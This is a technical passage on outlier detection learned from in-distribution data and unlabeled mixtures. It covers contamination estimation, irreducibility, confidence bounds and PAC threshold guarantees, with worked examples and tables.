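Their experiments use standard datasets for two-class problems, with one class as ID data and the other as outliers. The learner sees ID training data and an unlabeled half of the test set, and its AUC is measured on the other half. The ID-only detector thresholds a kernel density estimate, which is a sum of small Gaussian bumps, one at each sample. The mixture detector thresholds the ratio of two such estimates. The table gives the mean AUC for five of the datasets.

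| Dataset (features) | ID only | Mixture, π = 0.5 | Mixture, π = 0.2 | Mixture, π = 0.1 | Mixture, π = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana (2) | 92.4% | 93.9% | 91.5% | 89.1% | 54.0% |
| Thyroid (5) | 98.5% | 96.6% | 88.9% | 78.6% | 59.0% |
| Waveform (21) | 76.1% | 95.8% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 48.7% |
| Ionosphere (34) | 25.6% | 92.6% | 69.5% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Splice (60) | 41.5% | 93.5% | 70.2% | 63.0% | 52.3% |

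The mixture detector beat the ID-only detector on 14 of the 18 datasets at $\pi = 0.5$, on 8 at $\pi = 0.2$ and on 7 at $\pi = 0.1$. The seven datasets where it won at $\pi = 0.1$ all have at least 20 features. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the assumption that outliers are evenly spread becomes less accurate as the number of features grows. On ionosphere, splice and one other dataset, the ID-only detector did worse than random guessing, so the outliers there tended to lie where it estimated a high ID density.

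The losses at low contamination are partly due to how little data the learner had. In the smallest datasets at $\pi = 0.1$, the unlabeled sample contained fewer than ten outliers. The ID-only detector was clearly the better choice there, even though only the mixture detector is consistent for every outlier distribution.

When the unlabeled sample contains no outliers ($\pi = 0$), the learner is trying to separate two samples from the same distribution, and its AUC is close to 50%. As a safeguard, Blanchard and colleagues add uniform artificial points to the unlabeled sample. If there are no real outliers, the classifier then learns a level set of the ID density, as in Steinwart and colleagues' method. Any real outliers should outweigh the artificial points if the artificial share $p$ is small.

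The right $p$ depends on the unknown $\pi$. When $\pi = 0$, the bound on the level-set detector's excess error grows like $1/p$. When $\pi > 0$, the artificial points add at most $p/(\pi(1-p))$ to the bound on the excess miss rate. At $\pi = 0.1$, this is about 10 percentage points for $p = 1\%$ and 1 point for $p = 0.1\%$.

The experiments used far more artificial points, between 10% and 100% of the number of unlabeled inputs. Even the smallest of these amounts makes the bound useless at $\pi = 0.1$, but the method still worked well. At that contamination level, adding half as many artificial points as unlabeled inputs gave the best average rank among five methods, 2.28, compared with 2.83 for the ID-only detector and 4.00 for the plain mixture detector. Its lead over the ID-only detector was not statistically significant.

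### When the unlabeled data are shifted

The guarantee covers only outliers distributed like those in the mixture. Suppose the unlabeled outliers have density $2x$, as before, but the test outliers have density $2(1-x)$. The learner still flags everything above 0.95 and catches only 0.25% of the test outliers. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch 5% of them. More training data doesn't fix this, because it only brings the learner closer to the same detector. The problem doesn't arise if the user only wants to find the outliers in the unlabeled batch, a setting Blanchard and colleagues also tested.

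A shift in the ID part of the mixture can be just as damaging. Let the outliers have density $2(1-x)$ in both training and testing, so that the detector should flag inputs below 0.05. But suppose the ID inputs in the unlabeled sample come from a slightly different source and have density $0.8 + 0.4x$ instead of 1. With $\pi = 0.1$, the mixture has density

$$0.9(0.8 + 0.4x) + 0.1 \cdot 2(1-x) = 0.92 + 0.16x,$$

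which increases with $x$, so the learner flags inputs above 0.95. The ID inputs make up 90% of the mixture, and a mild change in them outweighs the outliers.

Auxiliary image collections can have both problems. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that collections gathered from the internet often contain ID images, which are expensive to remove by hand. By the reduction, these images would do little harm if distributed like the ID training data. If they made up 30% of the collection, $\pi$ would be 0.7, and errors on the mixture would grow by a factor of only 1.4. But images from another dataset usually differ from the training images in low-level ways as well as in content. Peng and colleagues warn that a network trained on an uncleaned collection focuses on these differences and then detects outliers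 poorly when test images come from an unfamiliar source. In the benchmarks they use, the test outliers may also belong to categories absent from the unlabeled set. Their method, like several others, tries to sort the unlabeled images before training on them.

A guarantee for shifted unlabeled data is possible if the ID data and outliers don't overlap. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, consider a test stream $P_{\text{test}}$, with ID inputs and outliers together, and unlabeled samples from a different distribution $P_U$. They assume that some detector in $H$ makes no errors on the test stream, and that for known constants $B \ge 1$ and $q \ge 1$, every set $S$ satisfies

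$$P_{\text{test}}(S) \le B\,P_U(S)^{1/q}.$$

With $q = 1$, this is the covering condition from the section on unseen outliers, applied to the whole test stream. $P_U$ may contain any amount of irrelevant data, and its ID inputs needn't be distributed like the training data, as long as it puts enough probability wherever test inputs can occur. Every class of finite VC dimension $d$ is then learnable from about $(d + \ln(1/\delta))(B/\varepsilon)^{2q}$ samples of each kind, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For $d = 10$, $B = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the main term is 16,000 with $q = 1$ and about 26 million with $q = 2$.

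An example from the paper shows why treating $P_U$ as the second class no longer works. ID data are uniform on $[-1,1]$, unlabeled data are uniform on $[-2,2]$, and each detector in $H$ accepts everything on one side of a threshold. Outliers make up a third of the test stream, and they lie between $-2$ and $-1$ in one case and between 1 and 2 in the other. A perfect detector exists in each case, but the training data are the same in both, so any single detector in $H$ has a risk of at least 1/3 in one of the two cases.

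Lee and colleagues' learner avoids this by combining several detectors. In each round, it chooses a detector that accepts nearly all ID samples and as few of the remaining unlabeled samples as possible, then discards the unlabeled samples that the detector rejects. The final detector accepts an input only if the detectors from all rounds accept it. In the example, the first round might remove everything below $-1$ and the second everything above 1, leaving the interval $[-1,1]$. This interval is correct in both cases, although it isn't in $H$.

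The number of rounds is limited because each useful round removes a substantial part of $P_U$. If outliers in the accepted region still make up more than $\varepsilon$ of the test stream, they occupy a region with probability at least $(\varepsilon/B)^q$ under $P_U$. The perfect detector would flag that whole region, so the next detector flags about as much or more. This can happen at most about $(B/\varepsilon)^q$ times, or about 40 times for $B = 2$, $q = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

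Finding the best detector in each round can take a very long time, and later work looks for cases where it doesn't. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for ID data that fill a union of intervals. For Gaussian unlabeled data, *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) relates the computational difficulty to how many moments of the ID distribution can match those of the Gaussian. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead reweights the training data to adapt to distribution shift, and reports good experimental results without assuming a particular type of shift.

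Lee and colleagues expect their covering condition to be natural in many applications, because unlabeled data often come from a broader source than the test inputs. A hospital might compare its own confirmed cases with records from the whole country. A broad source can still contain very few of the outliers that appear at test time. A web collection in which one photograph in a billion shows a scratched screw may technically cover a factory's defects. But if such screws make up 10% of the test stream, $B$ is at least 100 million when $q = 1$.

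## Estimating how many outliers a mixture contains

A user can train the Neyman–Pearson detector on ID samples and an unlabeled mixture without knowing the contamination $\pi$, but needs $\pi$ to find out how many outliers the detector misses. Solving the earlier formula for the share of the mixture that a detector accepts gives the miss rate:

$$\text{Miss}(h) = \frac{P_X(h(x)=1) - (1-\pi)(1-\text{FA}(h))}{\pi}.$$

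The two samples provide estimates of both rates on the right, so only $\pi$ is unknown. A user who wants the lowest total error on the mixture also needs $\pi$, because the best detector flags $x$ when $p_X(x) > 2(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Other users may only want to know whether the batch contains any outliers, which is the case when $\pi > 0$.

The two samples don't determine $\pi$ without a further assumption. In the earlier example, where $P_{\text{in}}$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the unlabeled density $0.9 + 0.2x$ could come from contamination 0.1 with outlier density $2x$, or from contamination 0.2 with outlier density $0.5 + x$. The table adds two more explanations of the same mixture and shows what each implies for the detector that flags everything above 0.95.

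| Contamination π | Outlier density | Miss rate | Share of alarms that are outliers | Detector with the lowest total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2x | 90.3% | 18% | Accepts everything |
| 0.2 | 0.5 + x | 92.6% | 27% | Accepts everything |
| 0.5 | 0.8 + 0.4x | 94.1% | 54% | Flags everything above 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 + 0.2x | 94.5% | 100% | Flags everything |

Any contamination from 0.1 to 1 fits this mixture, because we can always relabel some of the ID data as outliers. *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions* (Jain, White and colleagues, 2016) proves that, in general, every ID share up to some maximum fits the data equally well.

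### Irreducibility

The two samples do determine that maximum. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, write the largest share of $P_{\text{in}}$ that the mixture can contain as

$$\kappa = \inf_{C:\,P_{\text{in}}(C)>0} \frac{P_X(C)}{P_{\text{in}}(C)}.$$

If both distributions have densities, $\kappa$ is the lowest value of $p_X/p_{\text{in}}$ where ID data occur, ignoring sets of probability zero. To prove the formula, suppose the mixture contains a share $b$ of $P_{\text{in}}$. Then $P_X(C) \ge b\,P_{\text{in}}(C)$ for every set $C$, so $b$ is at most $P_X(C)/P_{\text{in}}(C)$ whenever $P_{\text{in}}(C) > 0$, and therefore at most $\kappa$. A share of exactly $\kappa$ is possible because $P_X(C) - \kappa P_{\text{in}}(C)$ is never negative. If $\kappa < 1$, dividing this difference by $1-\kappa$ gives a distribution for the rest of the mixture.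 If $\kappa = 1$, the mixture is all ID data.

Now substitute the true composition of the mixture. For every $C$ with $P_{\text{in}}(C) > 0$,

$$\frac{P_X(C)}{P_{\text{in}}(C)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(C)}{P_{\text{in}}(C)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\kappa_{\text{out}},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{out}}$ is the largest share of $P_{\text{in}}$ that $P_{\text{out}}$ itself can contain. The outlier distribution is irreducible with respect to $P_{\text{in}}$ if $\kappa_{\text{out}} = 0$, meaning that it isn't a mixture with a positive share of $P_{\text{in}}$. In that case $\pi = 1 - \kappa$, and since $\kappa$ depends only on $P_X$ and $P_{\text{in}}$, the contamination is identifiable. Estimating $\kappa$ from the two samples is known as mixture proportion estimation.

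In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.9, the lowest value of $0.9 + 0.2x$. The density $2x$ is irreducible because it falls to zero at the lower end of the interval. The density $0.5 + x$ never falls below 0.5, so it is not irreducible. It is an even mixture of the ID density and $2x$. If outliers with density $0.5 + x$ make up 0.2 of the mixture, $1-\kappa$ is 0.1, because half of those outliers are distributed exactly like ID data.

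Without irreducibility, $1-\kappa$ equals $\pi(1-\kappa_{\text{out}})$, which underestimates the proportion of outliers. It is still the smallest proportion consistent with the mixture, so Blanchard and colleagues define $\pi$ as this minimum when they estimate it.

### Overlapping distributions that satisfy it

Irreducibility is a much weaker condition than disjoint supports. The density $2x$ satisfies it even though outliers can appear anywhere in the ID interval. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, note that it also holds for two Gaussians with different means if the known distribution's variance is at least as large as the unknown one's. The healthy and high blood-pressure readings in the earlier example meet this condition, since their means are 120 and 150 and both standard deviations are 10. The ratio of the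 high-reading density to the healthy density is 1.1% at 120 and falls toward zero at lower readings.

If the high readings have a standard deviation of 20 instead, irreducibility fails. The ratio reaches its minimum of 11% at 110 and rises again below that, because the wider distribution has heavier tails on both sides. A true contamination of 10% would look like 8.9%. The error shrinks quickly as the means move apart. If the high readings have a mean of 180, the lowest ratio is only 0.12%.

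Outliers spread over the whole input space can cause a larger error. If ID data are uniform on $[0,1]$ and outliers are uniform on $[0,2]$, then $\kappa_{\text{out}} = 1/2$ and the estimate converges to half the true contamination. Many detectors assume a uniform background for outliers. Under that assumption, irreducibility fails whenever the ID density is bounded and the background covers the ID data.

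### A lower confidence bound

Every detector gives a lower bound on $\pi$. The inputs it accepts include at least the accepted ID data, so $P_X(h=1) \ge (1-\pi)P_{\text{in}}(h=1)$, and rearranging gives

$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{P_X(h(x)=1)}{P_{\text{in}}(h(x)=1)}.$$

Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a confidence bound by allowing for sampling error. Let $\hat{P}_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat{P}_X$ be the shares in the $n$ ID samples and the $m$ unlabeled ones. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be a margin such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the acceptance rates of all detectors in $H$ on $n$ samples are within $\varepsilon_n$ of their true values. For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality gives $\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\ln(2|H|/\delta)/(2n)}$. The bound is

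$$\hat{\pi}^- = 1 - \inf_{h \in H} \frac{\hat{P}_X(h(x)=1) + \varepsilon_m}{\hat{P}_{\text{in}}(h(x)=1) - \varepsilon_n},$$

where the ratio counts as 1 if the denominator isn't positive. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, $\hat{\pi}^-$ is at most $\pi$, whatever the two distributions are. It is valid even without irreducibility.

The search over $H$ has to balance two errors. A detector that accepts only a small region where outliers are very rare has a ratio close to $\kappa$, but with few samples in that region the margins matter more. The table shows this for detectors that accept everything up to a cutoff, with true contamination 10%, 95% confidence and sample shares equal to their expected values. (For such detectors, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the margin $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.)

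| Samples of each kind | Bound, outlier density 2x | Best cutoff | Bound, outliers uniform on [0.5, 1] | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | None | 4.2% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.9% | 0.31 | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.6% | 0.17 | 9.4% | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 8.9% | 0.05 | 9.9% | 0.5 |

The bound can also be used to test for outliers. If $\hat{\pi}^- > 0$, some detector accepts a larger share of the ID sample than of the unlabeled one, by more than sampling error can explain. A bound of zero doesn't show that the batch has no outliers. Deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution is known in statistics as the two-sample problem. With outlier density $2x$, the largest difference between the shares accepted is 2.5 percentage points, at cutoff 0.5, so the test needs about 14,000 samples of each kind.

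With richer and richer classes of detectors, and confidence that rises with the sample sizes, the lower bound converges to $\pi$ for every irreducible pair of distributions. (Sanderson and Scott point out that the almost-sure version of this theorem also needs a restriction on how the two sample sizes grow relative to each other.)

### Why no upper bound exists

A matching upper bound would let a user certify that a batch contains, say, at most 1% outliers. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound can hold for all distributions unless the input space is finite.

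A small change to the ID distribution shows why. Suppose $P_{\text{in}}$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and compare two unlabeled sources. The first is $P_{\text{in}}$ itself, so $\pi = 0$. The second is uniform on $[0,1]$ with a gap of length $10^{-9}$ removed. ID data sometimes fall in the gap but data from the second source never do, so the second source has $\kappa = 0$ and $\pi = 1$. Among a million samples from the first source, the probability that any fall in the gap is at most 0.1%, and if none do, they are distributed exactly like samples from the second. An upper bound on $\pi$ that is valid 95% of the time must equal 1 at least 95% of the time for the second source. It must therefore also equal 1 at least 94.9% of the time for the first, which contains no outliers.

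The same two sources rule out a guaranteed rate of convergence. An estimator behaves almost identically on both, and any estimate's distances from 0 and 1 add up to at least 1, so the average error on at least one source is at least about 1/2. With more data, a narrower gap would cause the same problem. An estimator can converge for every pair of distributions, but no sample size guarantees a given accuracy for all of them.

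A user who needs an upper limit on $\pi$ has to get it from outside the two samples. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues use such a limit to set an alarm threshold, and they try nine estimators of $\pi$ for cases where no limit is available.

### A condition that gives a rate

Convergence can be slow even for ordinary-looking distributions. Let the outliers have density $(k+1)x^k$ on $[0,1]$ for some $k > 0$, which is irreducible with respect to the uniform distribution. A detector with cutoff $t$ has the ratio $1 - \pi + \pi t^k$, so $t$ must approach zero for the bound to approach $\pi$. Choosing $t$ to balance the excess $\pi t^k$ against a sampling error of about $2\varepsilon_n/t$ (with equal sample sizes) makes the total error shrink like $n^{-k/(2k+2)}$. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data when $k = 1$ and about 4 million times as much when $k = 0.1$.

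The problem disappears if outliers avoid part of the ID data entirely. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues assume that the support of $P_{\text{in}}$ is not contained in the support of $P_{\text{out}}$. Some region $C$ then contains ID data but no outliers, and its ratio is exactly $1-\pi$. The learner no longer has to look at ever smaller regions. It also doesn't need to know where $C$ is, as long as $H$ includes a detector that accepts such a region; the class of all balls is rich enough in ordinary space. For large enough samples, the error is at most

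$$K\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - 2/n - 2/m$. Outliers uniform on $[0.5, 1]$ satisfy the condition, which is why the bound in the table rises so much faster for them.

The condition gives a rate for each pair of distributions, but the constant $K$ and the sample size at which the guarantee starts depend on the pair. The condition therefore doesn't give one sample size that works for all pairs. For example, the source with the tiny gap satisfies the condition, but the estimator needs billions of samples to detect the gap.

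### Whether irreducibility holds in practice

Sanderson and Scott consider the support condition reasonable in many classification problems. For example, some handwritten digits are so clear that nobody could mistake them for another digit, even though sloppy ones can be ambiguous. In detection, the corresponding assumption is that some ID inputs look unlike anything an outlier source would produce.

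Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that the irreducibility assumption may fail in many applications, and that users can't check it because they have no sample from $P_{\text{out}}$. The assumption fails whenever every input has at least some fixed positive chance of being an outlier. They propose regrouping, which chooses a region $A$ where outliers are rare relative to ID data and counts the outliers in $A$ as ID. The remaining outliers never fall in $A$, so they are irreducible with respect to the enlarged ID group. The estimated contamination becomes $\pi(1 - P_{\text{out}}(A))$, which is closer to the true $\pi$ than $\pi(1-\kappa_{\text{out}})$ if $P_{\text{out}}(A)$ is smaller than $\kappa_{\text{out}}$. For the density $0.5 + x$ with $\pi = 0.2$ and $A = [0, 0.1]$, regrouping improves the estimate from 0.1 to 0.189.

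The learner can't follow this recipe because it can't pick out the outliers in $A$ without labels. Yao and colleagues instead train a classifier to separate the two samples, then copy into the ID sample the 10% of unlabeled inputs that look most like ID data. On nine real datasets at three sample sizes, this lowered the average absolute error of all five estimators they tried, for example from 0.116 to 0.100 for the best one and from 0.157 to 0.136 for another. But on one dataset, Shuttle, it made three of the five estimators worse at every sample size.

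*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) shows that the practical version lacks the theoretical version's guarantee. The practical version copies ID inputs along with outliers, which always lowers the estimated ID share, even if the original estimate was correct. In the example with density $0.9 + 0.2x$ and equal sample sizes, the copies nearly double the ID density at the lower end. With unlimited data, the estimated contamination would be 48%, whether the true figure is 10% or 20%. Copying can still help when the original estimate of the ID share is too high, which may explain the gains that Yao and colleagues observed.

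Zhu and colleagues agree that irreducibility can fail, and give three applications. In each, the known component plays the part of the ID data:

- A detector measures gamma rays from cesium-137 mixed with background radiation, and the background covers all the energies that cesium emits.
- A company has data on past buyers of a product and wants to know what share of a new population will buy it, but no customer's profile makes a purchase certain.
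- A health survey has data on people who report a condition, and wants to know how many in another group will report it, but even people who certainly have it don't always say so.

They also say that irreducibility holds in many standard classification datasets, and they had to relabel some known-class examples as unknown to create violations. How often it fails in outlier detection has therefore not been measured, and probably depends on the outliers. If the outliers are photographs of other objects, many ID images resemble none of them, but this may not be true if the outliers are diffuse noise.

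### A weaker condition and a correction

Irreducibility amounts to assuming that some unlabeled inputs are almost certainly ID. Zhu and colleagues replace certainty with a known probability. Let $A$ be any region where ID data occur, and let $s$ be the highest probability, over inputs in $A$, that an unlabeled input there is ID. Then

$$1 - \pi = s \cdot \inf_{C \subseteq A,\ P_{\text{in}}(C)>0} \frac{P_X(C)}{P_{\text{in}}(C)}.$$

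This reduces to the earlier result when $A$ contains all the ID data and $s = 1$, and to Bayes' rule when $A$ shrinks to a single point. For the density $0.5 + x$ with $\pi = 0.2$, an expert who labels inputs near 0.5 would find that 80% are ID. The density ratio there is 1, so the ID share of the whole mixture must also be 80%. Labels from one small region can therefore distinguish contamination of 0.2 from 0.1, which no amount of unlabeled data can do.

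Their correction lets any existing estimator use such knowledge. The user supplies a function $a(x)$ that is at least the probability that an unlabeled input at $x$ is ID, and equals that probability somewhere in the ID data. The procedure keeps each unlabeled input with probability $a(x)$, runs the estimator on the remaining inputs, and multiplies the estimated ID share by the fraction of inputs kept.

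Discarding inputs at this rate is equivalent to removing only outliers from the mixture. The ID part of the unlabeled density at $x$ is $(1-\pi)p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and $a(x)$ is high enough that at least this much remains. Where $a(x)$ equals the true probability, nothing else remains, so the leftover outliers are irreducible. In the example, inputs near 0 are ID with probability $0.8/0.9 \approx 89\%$. If the user keeps 89% of the unlabeled inputs below 0.1 and all the others, 99% of the sample remains. The estimator then finds an ID share of 80.8%, and multiplying by 0.99 gives the correct 80%.

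If $a(x)$ is too high everywhere, the corrected estimate lies between the truth and the uncorrected one, so with enough data the correction doesn't make the estimate worse. This guarantee doesn't cover values of $a(x)$ that are too low, which can remove ID data and make the contamination estimate too high.

The table gives the average absolute error in the gamma-ray experiment, which uses 50,000 simulated measurements of cesium and 50,000 of the mixture. The true cesium share ranges from 10% to 75%, and $a(x)$ comes from a standard method for estimating a minimum background level.

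| Estimator | Original | With regrouping | With subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.013 |
| Elkan–Noto | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.027 |
| Kernel mean | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| TIcE | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

Across ten experimental settings and four estimators, subsampling had the lowest error in 37 of 40 comparisons, while regrouping was worse than the original estimator in 22. Subsampling had an advantage in this comparison because it received extra information in every setting, such as labels from a related source. Users without such information can't apply subsampling.

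### Several known classes and impure ID samples

If the ID data come in several labeled classes, their proportions may differ between the training set and the unlabeled mixture. An estimator that treats all ID data as one distribution would then count some ID data as outliers. Sanderson and Scott estimate the largest possible share of each known class in the mixture separately and attribute the remainder to the anomaly class. This works if, for each known class, no mixture of the other classes, including the anomaly class, contains a positive share of it. The errors can add up, so if the estimator overstates each of ten class shares by one percentage point, it understates the anomaly share by ten points.

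Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues extend the theory to label noise, where the ID sample also contains some outliers. Their motivating case is a detector that must distinguish neutrons from gamma rays without a pure training sample of either. The fission that produces neutrons also emits gamma rays, and background neutrons always contaminate measurements of a pure gamma-ray source. The unknown proportions are identifiable if the two contamination rates sum to less than one and each true distribution is irreducible with respect to the other.

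Suppose 5% of the ID sample are outliers and 70% of the second sample is ID. The second sample's distribution can then make up at most $0.05/0.3 \approx 16.7\%$ of the first, and the first can make up at most $0.7/0.95 \approx 73.7\%$ of the second. The learner can estimate both maximum shares from the data and solve two equations for the 5% and 70%. But requiring irreducibility in both directions excludes more cases. Two Gaussians with different variances always fail in one direction, because the wider one contains a positive share of the narrower one.

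## Finite-sample guarantees from unlabeled data

A user who knows an upper limit on the contamination can set an alarm threshold that catches a chosen share of the outliers. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) prove this for open category detection, the task of finding test inputs whose classes don't occur in the training data. Their motivating example is a classifier that counts insect species in freshwater samples for environmental monitoring. Without a detector, it would count unknown species as known ones. Biologists may have a fair idea of how many specimens belong to unknown species, and they can check each flagged specimen by hand.

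Unlabeled data can also support other guarantees. A learner can select likely outliers from the mixture and train a classifier on them, or it can leave some test inputs unclassified, with a guarantee of few errors on the rest.

### Catching a chosen share of the outliers

Liu and colleagues start from an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that look less like ID data. The detector accepts an input if its score is at most $t$. Let $F_{\text{in}}(t)$, $F_{\text{out}}(t)$ and $F_X(t)$ be the shares of ID data, outliers and the mixture with scores up to $t$, so that $F_{\text{out}}(t)$ is the miss rate. The earlier formula for the miss rate, which subtracts the ID part from the mixture, then becomes

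$$F_{\text{out}}(t) = \frac{F_X(t) - (1-\pi)F_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}.$$

The learner estimates $F_X$ and $F_{\text{in}}$ by the corresponding shares in its two samples. It then chooses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target $q$, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

Suppose $\pi = 0.1$ and $q = 5\%$. At one threshold, the detector accepts 90% of the ID sample and 81.3% of the mixture, so the estimated miss rate is $(0.813 - 0.81)/0.1 = 3\%$. At a higher threshold, it accepts 95% and 86.5%, and the estimate is 10%. Only the first estimate is below $q$, so the learner must choose the lower threshold, which has a 10% false-alarm rate. If sampling error had raised the accepted share of the mixture at that threshold from 81.3% to 81.8%, the estimated miss rate would have been 8% instead of 3%.

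To bound this sampling error, the proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With $n$ samples, the chance that a sample share is off by more than $u$ at any threshold is at most $2e^{-2nu^2}$. If both shares are within $u = \varepsilon\pi/(2-\pi)$ of the truth, the estimated miss rate is off by at most $(u + (1-\pi)u)/\pi = \varepsilon$. The two samples are independent, so both shares are this accurate with probability at least $(1 - 2e^{-2nu^2})^2$. Setting this probability equal to $1-\delta$ gives the theorem's sample size,

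$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2,$$

for each of the two samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the detector then misses at most a share $q + \varepsilon$ of the outliers.

For $\pi = 0.1$ and $q = \varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the theorem requires 315,463 ID samples and as many unlabeled ones to guarantee a miss rate below 10%. The unlabeled sample would contain about 31,500 outliers. If the outliers were labeled, 738 would be enough. At $\pi = 0.01$, the requirement rises to 34.6 million ID samples and as many unlabeled ones.

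The formula contains no VC dimension because the learner chooses only a threshold. The score can come from a network of any size, as long as the network wasn't trained on the samples used to set the threshold. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues score each ID input using only the parts of the detector that weren't trained on it. The guarantee also holds for any share of outliers at test time if they come from the same distribution as before.

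The guarantee still holds when the score is bad, but there are more false alarms. If the score has the same distribution for ID data and outliers, catching 95% of outliers means flagging 95% of ID data too. The learner can measure the false-alarm rate on its ID sample but can't choose it. The journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), adds a bound for this measurement. With 10,000 ID samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the true rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. The paper also shows how to divide a fixed number of samples between ID data and the mixture. At 10% contamination, a nearly even split is best, while at 90% about four fifths should come from the mixture.

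### The cost of a wrong contamination

The user may not know $\pi$ exactly, and the two samples can't provide an upper limit on $\pi$ valid for all distributions. If the user supplies a limit $\pi' \ge \pi$ from another source, the guarantee still holds with $\pi'$ in the formula, provided the score is admissible, meaning that at every threshold the detector accepts at least as large a share of ID data as of the mixture.

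But even a slight overestimate can be expensive. With $\pi'$ in place of $\pi$, the subtraction removes too little ID data, and the learner works with

$$F'_{\text{out}}(t) = \frac{\pi}{\pi'}F_{\text{out}}(t) + \left(1 - \frac{\pi}{\pi'}\right)F_{\text{in}}(t).$$

If $\pi = 0.10$ and $\pi' = 0.11$, 9.1% of these supposed outliers are ID data. To accept at most 5% of the supposed outliers, the detector can accept at most $0.05/0.091 = 55\%$ of ID data. Its false alarm rate is therefore at least 45%, even if the score separates ID from OOD data perfectly.

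The table shows the effect for invented scores. The scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for ID data and 3 for outliers. The true contamination is 10%, the target miss rate is 5%, and the samples are unlimited.

| Contamination the user assumes | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| 11% | 0.2% | 47% |
| 20% | Under 0.01% | 90% |

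The guarantee no longer holds if the fraction of outliers in the unlabeled data is underestimated, and estimators that rely on irreducibility converge to an underestimate whenever that condition fails. Adding a safety margin to the estimate increases false alarms.

Liu and colleagues tested contamination values 0.2 to 1 percentage points above the true one. On six standard datasets, this raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. With the correct contamination and a 5% target, false-alarm rates on these datasets ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and were higher on two image datasets. The journal version repeats the experiments with different sample sizes and reports false-alarm rates from 0.06% to 85%, a much wider range. At a rate of 85%, biologists with 9,000 specimens of known species would have to inspect 7,650 of them.

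The same method also fell short of its target detection rate of 98% when samples were small. The next table gives the average share of outliers it detected on nine-dimensional synthetic data, using the Isolation Forest score.

| Contamination | 100 samples of each kind | 10,000 samples of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 97.0% | 97.9% |

These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. With 10,000 samples at 10% contamination, 95 of 100 runs reached a detection rate that the theorem would guarantee only with about 862,000.

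### Filtering likely outliers by their gradients

Instead of setting a threshold on an existing score, a learner can use the mixture to train a new detector. Treating every unlabeled input as an outlier works in theory, but at 10% contamination nine out of ten of these supposed outliers are ID data. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, try to remove the ID data first. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), needs ID data with class labels and has five steps:

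1. Train a classifier on the ID data. For each ID input, compute the gradient of the loss, a vector that shows how the loss on that input changes with each of the network's parameters. Average these gradients.
2. Give each unlabeled input the label that the network predicts for it, compute its gradient, and subtract the ID average.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the resulting vectors have the largest sum of squared projections. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that they form.
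4. Score each unlabeled input by its squared projection on $v$. Keep the inputs with scores above a threshold $T$ as candidate outliers, with $T$ set so that, for example, 95% of ID data score below it.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the ID data from the candidates.

For example, suppose the network has two parameters and the mixture contains 900 ID inputs and 100 outliers. After the subtraction, the ID vectors are $(\pm 0.1, \pm 0.1)$ in equal numbers and each outlier's vector is $(3, 0)$. The sum of squared projections is 909 horizontally and 9 vertically, so $v$ is horizontal. Outliers then score 9 and ID inputs 0.01. But if the ID vectors were $(\pm 0.1, \pm 1.5)$, the vertical sum would be 2,025 and $v$ would be vertical. ID inputs would then score 2.25 and outliers zero, so the filter would select only ID data.

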